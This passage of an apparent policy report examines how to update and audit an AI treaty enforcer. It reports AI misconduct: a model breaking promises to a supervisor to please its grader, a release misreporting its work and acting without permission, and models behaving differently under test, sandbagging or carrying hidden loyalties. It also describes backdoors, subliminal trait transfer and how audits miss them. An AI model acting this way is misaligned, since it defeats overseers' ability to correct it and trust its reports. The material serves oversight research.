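| Retraining on split runs, with a different expert panel marking the test | Vote | The engineers depart from the agreed protocol |
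| Predicting violations before they happen | Amendment | The enforcer gets a new job |
| Raising the limits on error rates | Amendment | A majority could otherwise loosen the test to pass a biased update |

The limits on error rates should allow for the changes a repair is meant to make. In the worked example, the plan could let A's missed violation rate on split runs fall as far as B's. On all other cases, it could require the changes in the two parties' error rates to differ by no more than 1 point.

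The treaty should also adopt the American rule that a product must be good enough without its planned changes. Otherwise A might ratify a biased enforcer because B promised that the first update would fix it, and B could then obstruct the update. The treaty should not copy the FDA's practice of letting a company adapt a device differently for different hospitals, because an enforcer adapted separately to A and B would hold them to different standards.

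Negotiating the list would not be easy. Feng and colleagues point out that a company gains by listing as many future changes as its regulator will accept. A party with many laboratories might likewise push for a vague category such as "better recognition of scientific computing" and later use it to justify leniency. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has agreed on principles for such plans, and these could serve as a model for a common format. But each national regulator still decides for its own market, whereas the parties to a treaty would have to share one plan.

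### No regulator stands above the parties

In the American system, the company first decides whether a change fits its plan. It documents the decision, and the FDA does not intend to review the change again. The FDA can trust the company with this decision because it can act against a company that abuses that trust. It also has no product that competes with the company's.

States in a treaty have no such authority above them. Suppose the engineers classify an update as retraining on split runs, but A argues that it extends the enforcer's reach to ordinary campuses. B is A's rival and cannot judge neutrally, and a conference full of B's allies would be little better. The sealed-case test would settle part of the argument, because it measures what happens to campuses regardless of how the engineers classify the update. A panel appointed jointly by the parties before any dispute could decide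 the rest.

The treaty could also borrow the legal consequence of breaking a plan. If engineers installed a version outside the plan, its findings would have no legal force until a vote approved that version. This would deter abuse without punishing a state. It would also tempt an accused party to challenge the update that led to the accusation, so the treaty should require parties to raise any challenge during the notice period, before the new version is used to judge a case.

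### Small permitted changes can add up

As the worked example showed, updates that each pass the test can together move enforcement well beyond what the parties would have ratified. Each step is hard to catch. With 8,700 cases per party and 4 per cent of verdicts changing, an update that favours B by 0.3 percentage points would pass a test with a 1-point margin about three times in four.

When Feng and colleagues simulated drift, about nine updates lowered the share of sick patients the software recognised from 78.8 to 71.5 per cent. The share of healthy patients it correctly cleared fell almost as much.

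Measuring every version against the original makes this much harder. Four updates of 0.3 points add up to 1.2, which is beyond the margin. The test passes a shift that large at most one time in 20, so comparing the enforcer with the original would very probably stop the fourth update, if an earlier one had not already been stopped. American law has a related rule for companies that seek authorisation for a device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. They must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that its maker has since changed under a plan.

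But the original enforcer was faulty. If A's missed violation rate crept back up to its pre-repair level of 30 per cent, a comparison with the original would show no change. A comparison with the latest version would not reveal the problem either if each step was small.

Feng and colleagues found this weakness in a simulation where the software first improved and then went through periods of decline and recovery. It initially recognised 70 per cent of sick patients. When the regulator tested updates only against the original, it approved about 42 of them, and the final version recognised 75 per cent. When it tested updates against every approved version, the final version recognised 80 per cent. An enforcer treaty should therefore add each repaired version to the benchmarks for later updates, so that none can undo the repair.

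In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, a regulator using the stricter rule approved only about three of them. The software recognised 75 per cent of sick patients on average over the whole period, compared with 79 per cent when the regulator approved every update. An enforcer updated under the stricter rule would therefore keep known faults for longer.

The rule also becomes unreliable when conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) tries to address this limitation. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the better of two versions could later become the worse one. Updating under the strict rule then gave an average accuracy of 69 per cent, against 71 per cent for never updating. States, unlike patients, would also change their behaviour to fool the system assessing them. If A switched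 from splitting its training runs between buildings to splitting them between countries, the old test cases would measure how well the enforcer detected a trick that A no longer used.

Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. An enforcer's change plan could expire after two years unless the parties voted to renew it with new test cases and an agreed benchmark version. A party that benefited from one of the enforcer's faults might vote against renewal. If renewal failed, the enforcer would keep running, but engineers would need a vote for every update, including any fix for that fault.

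## When retraining changes more than intended

A change plan can permit retraining the enforcer on split training runs, but it cannot ensure that the retraining affects only how the enforcer handles split runs. AI companies have run into this problem repeatedly since 2025, and experiments show that the side effects can be far-reaching.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The engineers wanted a more intuitive default personality. Instead, the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

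OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a grading process scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

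Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new ratings probably made the flattery worse. If the parties to a treaty tested each change to an enforcer separately, they could miss the same kind of interaction, so they would have to test the final combination.

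OpenAI tested the combination before release. The new version did generally well on the company's standard question sets, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests required for release measured flattery, which OpenAI's own rules for its models discourage. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that had distorted the training, so it was unlikely to expose the fault.

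Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the user trial and later called this the wrong decision.

The sealed cases in the worked example could fail in the same way, because they cover only the kinds of facility and evidence that the parties thought to include. Inspectors who spent a few weeks working with a new enforcer might notice something the cases missed. But a party that disliked a repair could claim to have doubts about it. Doubts should therefore lead to extra test cases but not block an update by themselves.

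After withdrawing the update, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of another update, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness" but had become worse in two ways: it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Rewarding a model for finishing more work could plausibly teach it to skip asking, though other changes may have contributed. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar"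 (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). In 2025, OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked releases, so its standards seem to have tightened.

### A reward that spread beyond its target

A harmless fault shows more clearly how training spreads. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI rewarded playful language when training the model for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

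Engineers gave the reward only when the instructions for the Nerdy personality were present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which reinforced the habit.

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. It traced the cause only after a larger increase in GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and turned out to have the same tendency, which OpenAI had to patch with an instruction.

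Engineers might reward an enforcer for suspecting split meter readings, using only cases about data centres, and find that it now suspects them at hospitals too. This would resemble the first candidate in the worked example. If the engineers also trained the next enforcer on this one's verdicts, it could inherit the fault. They should therefore record which training examples came from earlier versions, so that they can remove those examples if they discover a fault.

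### What Grok's published instructions revealed

Changing a model's instructions can also have large effects. On 14 May 2025 Grok, an xAI chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

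Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to tighten its checks, monitor Grok around the clock and publish its instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in early July xAI updated Grok's published instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI attributed this to a different change, an update to other software that had fed Grok old instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions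 told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to take account of the tone of the post it was answering.

xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Four days after the incident, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through instructions, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both accounts could be right, since an instruction may bring out a tendency that the model learned in training.

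Publication let outsiders test some of this. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper ran Grok with the instructions xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A single average score would have hidden much of this movement because shifts in opposite directions offset each other, just as opposite errors can cancel out in the parties' net shift.

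Outsiders could also read each correction. When Grok 4 came out that month, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), a software developer, found the correction in the public record, a new sentence telling Grok to answer from "independent analysis". But according to xAI, Grok had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner. A model can make such an inference without being instructed to, so reading its instructions beforehand would not necessarily reveal it.

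Publishing one file also does not show what other software adds to the model's input. The parties to an enforcer treaty would need to see the complete text that the enforcer receives in each test case.

Even the complete and accurate text of an AI's instructions may not reveal how they will affect its behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant, asking for shorter messages. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm. After complaints about quality, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the request for brevity had lowered performance by 3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company withdrew the line four days after its release.

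Engineers can't take a single lesson out of a retrained model in this way. They could repeat the training without some of the examples and compare the results, but that would take much more time and computing, and the parties would have to test the new model again.

### How insecure code produced praise for Nazis

Training can have stranger side effects than flattery. In an experiment first reported in 2025, Betley and co-authors gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 programming tasks. The sample answers contained security holes that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this **emergent misalignment**. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

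The researchers trained other copies of the model on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone did not explain the effect. They suggested that the difference came from what each exchange implied about the assistant's intentions, since a teacher's request gives an innocent reason for writing bad code.

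The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study found misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the problem occurs because its questions were not chosen for their results. The treaty parties should settle their test cases before seeing the new enforcer for the same reason.

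Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. An enforcer would probably need a large model too, so the mostly reassuring results from smaller models may not apply to it.

### Why the damage spreads, and what limits it

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several rival explanations. One is that the training strengthens a villainous character latent in the model. Others emphasise the intent that the examples imply, or the training process. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a version of the last idea, in which general misbehaviour is a more stable solution for training than misbehaviour confined to one task.

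Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the villainous-character explanation and offer a way to predict where the damage will appear. Before the harmful training, they recorded the numbers each model computed internally for each prompt, then measured how close each test prompt's numbers were to the average for the training examples. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Rewriting the examples in a different format with the same content, such as turning bad medical advice into computer code, cut the effect by about half.

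If this method also works for an enforcer, engineers could use it to look for side effects before retraining. They might have spotted the university campuses by listing the facilities that the old model represents most like split training runs. The parties could then add more sealed cases of that kind. But the method would only help them choose where to look, and it could miss damage that appears far from the training examples.

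Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training sooner. In one run that trained the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, the model had learned 93 per cent of the task after eight of 40 steps, before any measurable misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. An enforcer's engineers could save several versions during retraining and submit the earliest one that repairs the fault. They would have to choose it using their own test cases rather than the sealed ones.

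Other remedies can leave the fault in place but make it harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations when training GPT-4o. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the examples, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3 per cent of the time when told to write its answers in a format resembling the programming tasks.

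They also tried to repair a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 10,000 harmless examples. This nearly eliminated misaligned answers in ordinary tests, but they were about ten times as common with the programming format, at 0.41 per cent. That rate is low for a chatbot, but in an enforcer judging 20,000 acts a year, it would produce about 80 wrong verdicts if every case contained the cue.

The study also revisited the control in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching. After this training, a different model, GPT-4.1, also behaved well in ordinary tests, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions resembled the classroom requests. GPT-4o was barely affected. The control was therefore less safe than it had first appeared, at least for GPT-4.1.

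A third remedy adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. This worked in ordinary tests, but several harmless instructions could bring the misalignment back. One of them used the same wording about offending "people who are politically correct" that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour. It produced especially high rates of misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but no notable misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code. A patch to an enforcer's instructions that is safe for one version could therefore cause harm after retraining, so the parties would have to retest the instructions with every new set of weights.

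These experiments used deliberately harmful examples, whereas an enforcer's engineers would train it on verdicts they believed to be correct, so the side effects should usually be milder. But the model could still learn the wrong reason for those verdicts. If every split run in the training examples belonged to Party A, for instance, the model might learn to associate cheating with Party A. Engineers could reduce this risk by using examples from both parties, including innocent facilities with several meters, and by giving the technical reason for each verdict. The sealed cases should include unrelated facilities whose records look like the training examples, because faults may appear only there.

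### Who grades the retraining

When engineers retrain an enforcer by reinforcement learning, someone has to score its verdicts. The model should learn to judge the evidence correctly, but it might instead learn to give whatever verdict the grader prefers. As long as the grader is right, its verdicts would look the same either way.

Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to distinguish them (Højmark, Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

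Both copies then received a programming task that required an editing tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use. A model that followed its developers' wishes should keep the promise more often when it believed the leadership wanted honesty. The late version of o3 did the reverse, breaking the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

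The documents needed to include both the grader and the leadership to make the model choose between them. If the documents had mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might have followed it, assuming that users and developers wanted the same thing.

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a setting where they learned to cheat on programming tests. In one model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred programming style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect varies widely between models.

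The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run that included no safety training, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The invented documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend. It is therefore too early to say how strongly other models learn to please their graders, but treaty drafters have good reason to guard against that tendency.

If Party B's experts graded the enforcer's retraining, the model could learn to anticipate their opinions, including any bias against Party A. Adding A's experts would help only partly, because graders from both parties could still reward verdicts that sounded persuasive over correct ones. When inspectors know the truth because they staged the case themselves, engineers should score the model's verdict against the known facts instead of using expert opinion.

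The people who grade the model during training should also not be the ones who mark the sealed test. Otherwise the model could pass by satisfying preferences it learned from them in training. Something similar happened with the GPT-4o update, when user approval both shaped the update and supported its release. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in training, so good scores in training are weak evidence of how it will judge real cases.

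### Choosing a repair that the parties can undo

The incidents suggest trying a patch first, mainly because it is easier to inspect and reverse. Its effects are not always smaller.

| | Patch | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Often limited to one task, but a single line can affect many | Can change any verdict, including on subjects absent from the examples |
| Reversibility | Engineers restore the old text, usually quickly | Engineers reinstall the old weights, if they have kept them |
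| Inspection | Parties can read every changed word and test the lines separately | Parties can read the training examples and scoring rules, but not the changed weights |

A patch may also leave the underlying fault in place. When OpenAI told GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins, it also published a command that let programmers remove the instruction and bring the goblins back. If only an instruction suppressed a bias against A in an enforcer's weights, anyone able to edit the instructions could restore the bias. The parties might accept such a patch temporarily while engineers prepared a proper repair.

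OpenAI used both methods to deal with the flattery. It changed GPT-4o's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, to reduce the harm, and on Monday began reinstalling the previous version. This **rollback** took about 24 hours. An enforcer that ran in one data centre might need less time if engineers had stored the old weights together with the instructions and supporting software. Restoring only the weights would not have fixed Grok in July, because a software change had caused the problem.

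OpenAI could also decide alone, whereas a conference of rival states would need far longer than a weekend to agree. The treaty could let its secretariat order a rollback as soon as the new version failed a test the parties had chosen in advance. The order could lapse after 30 days unless the parties confirmed it, so nobody could use a temporary rollback to cancel a repair permanently.

Rolling back an update also restores any fault it fixed. If the parties withdrew the repair for split training runs, Party A's violations would again be harder to detect, so A would have an incentive to look for reasons to demand a rollback. As with a disputed update, human inspectors could handle suspected split runs in the meantime.

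Reinstalling the old model would not undo the verdicts the faulty one had already issued. States might have responded to those verdicts by imposing sanctions or suspending their own obligations. The treaty could reduce that danger by delaying penalties for the first few weeks after an update and requiring inspectors to review every finding from a version the parties later withdrew.

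## Searching a new version for a hidden bias

If engineers loyal to Party B helped retrain the enforcer, Party A may suspect that they added more than the repair. The new version could pass the sealed-case test and still favour B in some rare situation, because random cases almost never contain a planted trigger. A would then want to investigate the model itself. How much A could find depends heavily on whether it can only submit cases and read the verdicts, or also has the weights, the training data and the old version.

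### What auditors find by asking questions

Researchers study this problem with auditing exercises, in which one group trains a model to have a secret objective and another tries to discover it. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and co-authors trained a language model to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing its tasks well, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

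*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, while methods that read its internal activity could recover the objective. If A can only question the enforcer, it learns almost nothing by asking whether the enforcer favours B, so it would have to ask indirectly.

AI systems can now do some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that attempted the same exercise using chat, data analysis and tools for reading the model's internal activity. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts and often stuck to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

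One model is a narrow basis for judging auditing methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to admit it. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

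| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had already held with the model | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper AI that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper AI that gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
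| A helper AI that gives the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

These three techniques did better than chat only when the helper, rather than the auditor, wrote the openings and texts.

Tools for reading internal activity helped less than the 2025 exercise might suggest. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by almost 4 points, perhaps because misleading signals distracted the auditor from better questions. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a current auditor would probably do better, but a current enforcer might also be harder to audit.

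The behaviour closest to an enforcer's bias was a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no tool for reading the model's internal activity helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to identify the habit in 29 of 32 audits of models with the weaker training against disclosure. A could try something similar by having the enforcer write imaginary case files. If B's ministries appeared in them unusually often, A would know to check for a bias involving those ministries.

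These success rates don't count false alarms. An auditor with ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong, and every model in the set had something to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to estimate how often an audit would wrongly flag one, and the three saboteurs had no training in concealment.

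An auditor's finding should therefore lead to more tests, as should an inspector's doubts about an update. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors struggled to think of the right hypothesis but could check one fairly easily. If A's auditor suspected leniency towards B's ministries, the parties could prepare sealed cases about ministries in both countries and compare the verdicts.

### Models with a secret loyalty

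Lamerton and Roger studied a fault closer to what A would fear. A model with a **secret loyalty**, as they call it, advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. They trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only in conversations with a certain kind of user. The models showed this favouritism in about 70 per cent of such conversations, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations with other users, and at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

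The researchers then audited the models with five questioning techniques, giving the auditors different amounts of information. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user brought it out. When auditors knew the politician, the best technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most did far worse. Petri, the automated testing program, could not distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless the researchers specified both the politician and the kind of user.

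Party A has an advantage over those auditors, because only a few states would gain from a biased enforcer. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of suspected beneficiary and situation, which they consider too expensive when both lists are long. With 20 parties, 50 kinds of case and 20 trials of each combination, A would need 20,000 trials, which is manageable for software. But the search can find the bias only if one of the 50 kinds of case triggers it.

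A would also need an honest model for comparison. When auditors prompted for the loyalty as directly as possible, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations even without any loyalty training. A could use the old enforcer, but the comparison would not expose a loyalty that both versions shared.

A bias could also go undetected if the model recognises that it is being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hua and co-authors, who used access to a model's weights to alter its internal activity so that, although it recognised evaluations, it would act as it does in ordinary use. They also cite an exercise in which auditors limited to questions and answers could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The parties could look for signs of this by comparing the enforcer's error rates on sealed cases with its error rates on real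 cases that inspectors later settled. If it treated A and B equally in the tests but not in real cases, the tests would be failing to show how it behaves in use.

### Why reading the training data is not enough

Screening the training data worked better than questioning the loyal models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random samples looked. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When about 3 per cent was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but a single bad example is enough to start an investigation, and the parties could screen every example instead of 100.

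Screening only catches examples that look wrong. In 2025 Cloud and co-authors reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They called this **subliminal learning**. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained another model, the student, on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the cat.

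In Cloud and co-authors' experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from different random weights. Their explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that three animal preferences did not transfer between two model families.

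A shared starting point now looks less essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted those in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than any comparison student did. When the teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97 per cent of trials, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, it happened in 19 per cent of trials, where the rise was typically less than 1 point, though a few rises were large, up to 61 points.

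This effect would be strongest in an enforcer if the training material came from a closely related model. Engineers might save time by having a copy of the old enforcer write practice cases for the new one. If somebody had given that copy a preference for B, the new enforcer could pick it up from cases about weather centres that never mention B, and A could read every case without finding anything to object to.

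If the engineers recorded which examples came from earlier versions, the parties could examine those versions too. They could also require that examples come from people or an unrelated model, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Testing the model that wrote the examples might not show how much bias the new version picked up. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how the teachers had acquired those preferences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait alone can miss, so A should also look for favours to B's allies.

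Statistical tests may reveal some biases that auditors cannot find by reading a model's output. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists in which each number appeared as often as in the teacher's lists but in random order. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. So part of the signal lies in how often each number appears, and auditors could compare these frequencies with those from a model they trust. Nobody has shown that this would work for long written cases.

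### Comparing the internal activity of two versions

A can also examine how the retraining changed the model. **Model diffing** compares two versions' internal activity, the numbers each computes between input and answer. An auditor using it doesn't have to guess in advance what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to programmers reviewing only the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it.

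Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of it:

1. They gave both versions the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the internal activity at the first few words.
2. They subtracted the old version's numbers from the new version's and averaged the result.
3. They translated the average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the new version's activity and watched how its answers changed.

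The difference revealed the subject of the retraining even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and enlarging it made the model answer unrelated requests with recipes. Another model was a student from the subliminal learning experiments, trained only on numbers, and the comparison revealed its preference for cats before the auditor had asked it anything.

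Across 33 retrained models, an AI auditor with these results and five questions identified the general purpose of the training 91 per cent of the time. An auditor without the results did so 39 per cent of the time, even with 50 questions. On the details of the training, the first auditor earned a high grade for 30 per cent of the models and the second for 1 per cent.

If the update is honest, the comparison should mostly turn up words related to the repair, such as "meter" and "building". A would look for anything the repair does not explain, such as the name of a country. But a strong trace from the repair might hide a weak one from a bias.

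The traces fade when the training data are more varied. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. When there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, the auditors on average identified no more than the general topic. The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few or no traces. A replacement for the enforcer would go through such training, so this method would probably reveal least about the largest updates.

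Varied training examples help keep retraining from affecting other verdicts, but they also make it harder to inspect an update for a hidden bias. Engineers should still use them, because every update risks side effects, while only some risk sabotage. The parties should not assume an update is unbiased because its training left only a faint trace.

Newer methods may recover some of what is lost. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions give to every possible next word, and lists the words that the new version favours more. It found hidden objectives in settings where an earlier method had failed. The secretariat could supply these probabilities without handing over the weights, which may suit parties that fear leaks. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model describing how two versions'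 behaviour differs did about as well as a method based on their internal activity. For replacements, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends the comparison to models with different designs.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

All these methods search for faults that leave some evidence. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors leave no evidence an auditor could find in any practical amount of computing time. Their proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. If a bank used a classifier with such a backdoor to approve loans, anyone with the backdoor's secret key could alter any application very slightly and get the answer they wanted.

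If auditors can only submit inputs, the result holds for any classifier. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Even if an auditor could test both the honest and the tampered model, they could not find an input on which the two differ, so the paired test in the worked example would show no shift. The proof does not rule out finding the backdoor by reading the weights.

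Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an auditor with a model's weights and training data may still be unable to tell a tampered model from an untampered one. This rules out a general guarantee that inspection will succeed. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, one of them with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers, so the proof does not show that a backdoor in one could escape every inspection.

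The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and AI systems overturned several beliefs of that kind in 2026. A solution would help A, because a problem that protects a backdoor stops protecting it once auditors can solve it. So far the assumptions seem to have survived:

- **Digital signatures.** On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The 2022 proof needs only some secure signature scheme, so it stands as long as one exists.
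- **Lattices.** One of the full-access proofs depends on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a faster quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack on unstructured ones, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. The backdoor proof appears to need only the unstructured kind.
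- **Planted cliques.** The other full-access proof depends on the difficulty of finding a small group of fully connected points that somebody has hidden in a random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no efficient method is known when the group is small enough. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), from November, still builds encryption on this assumption.

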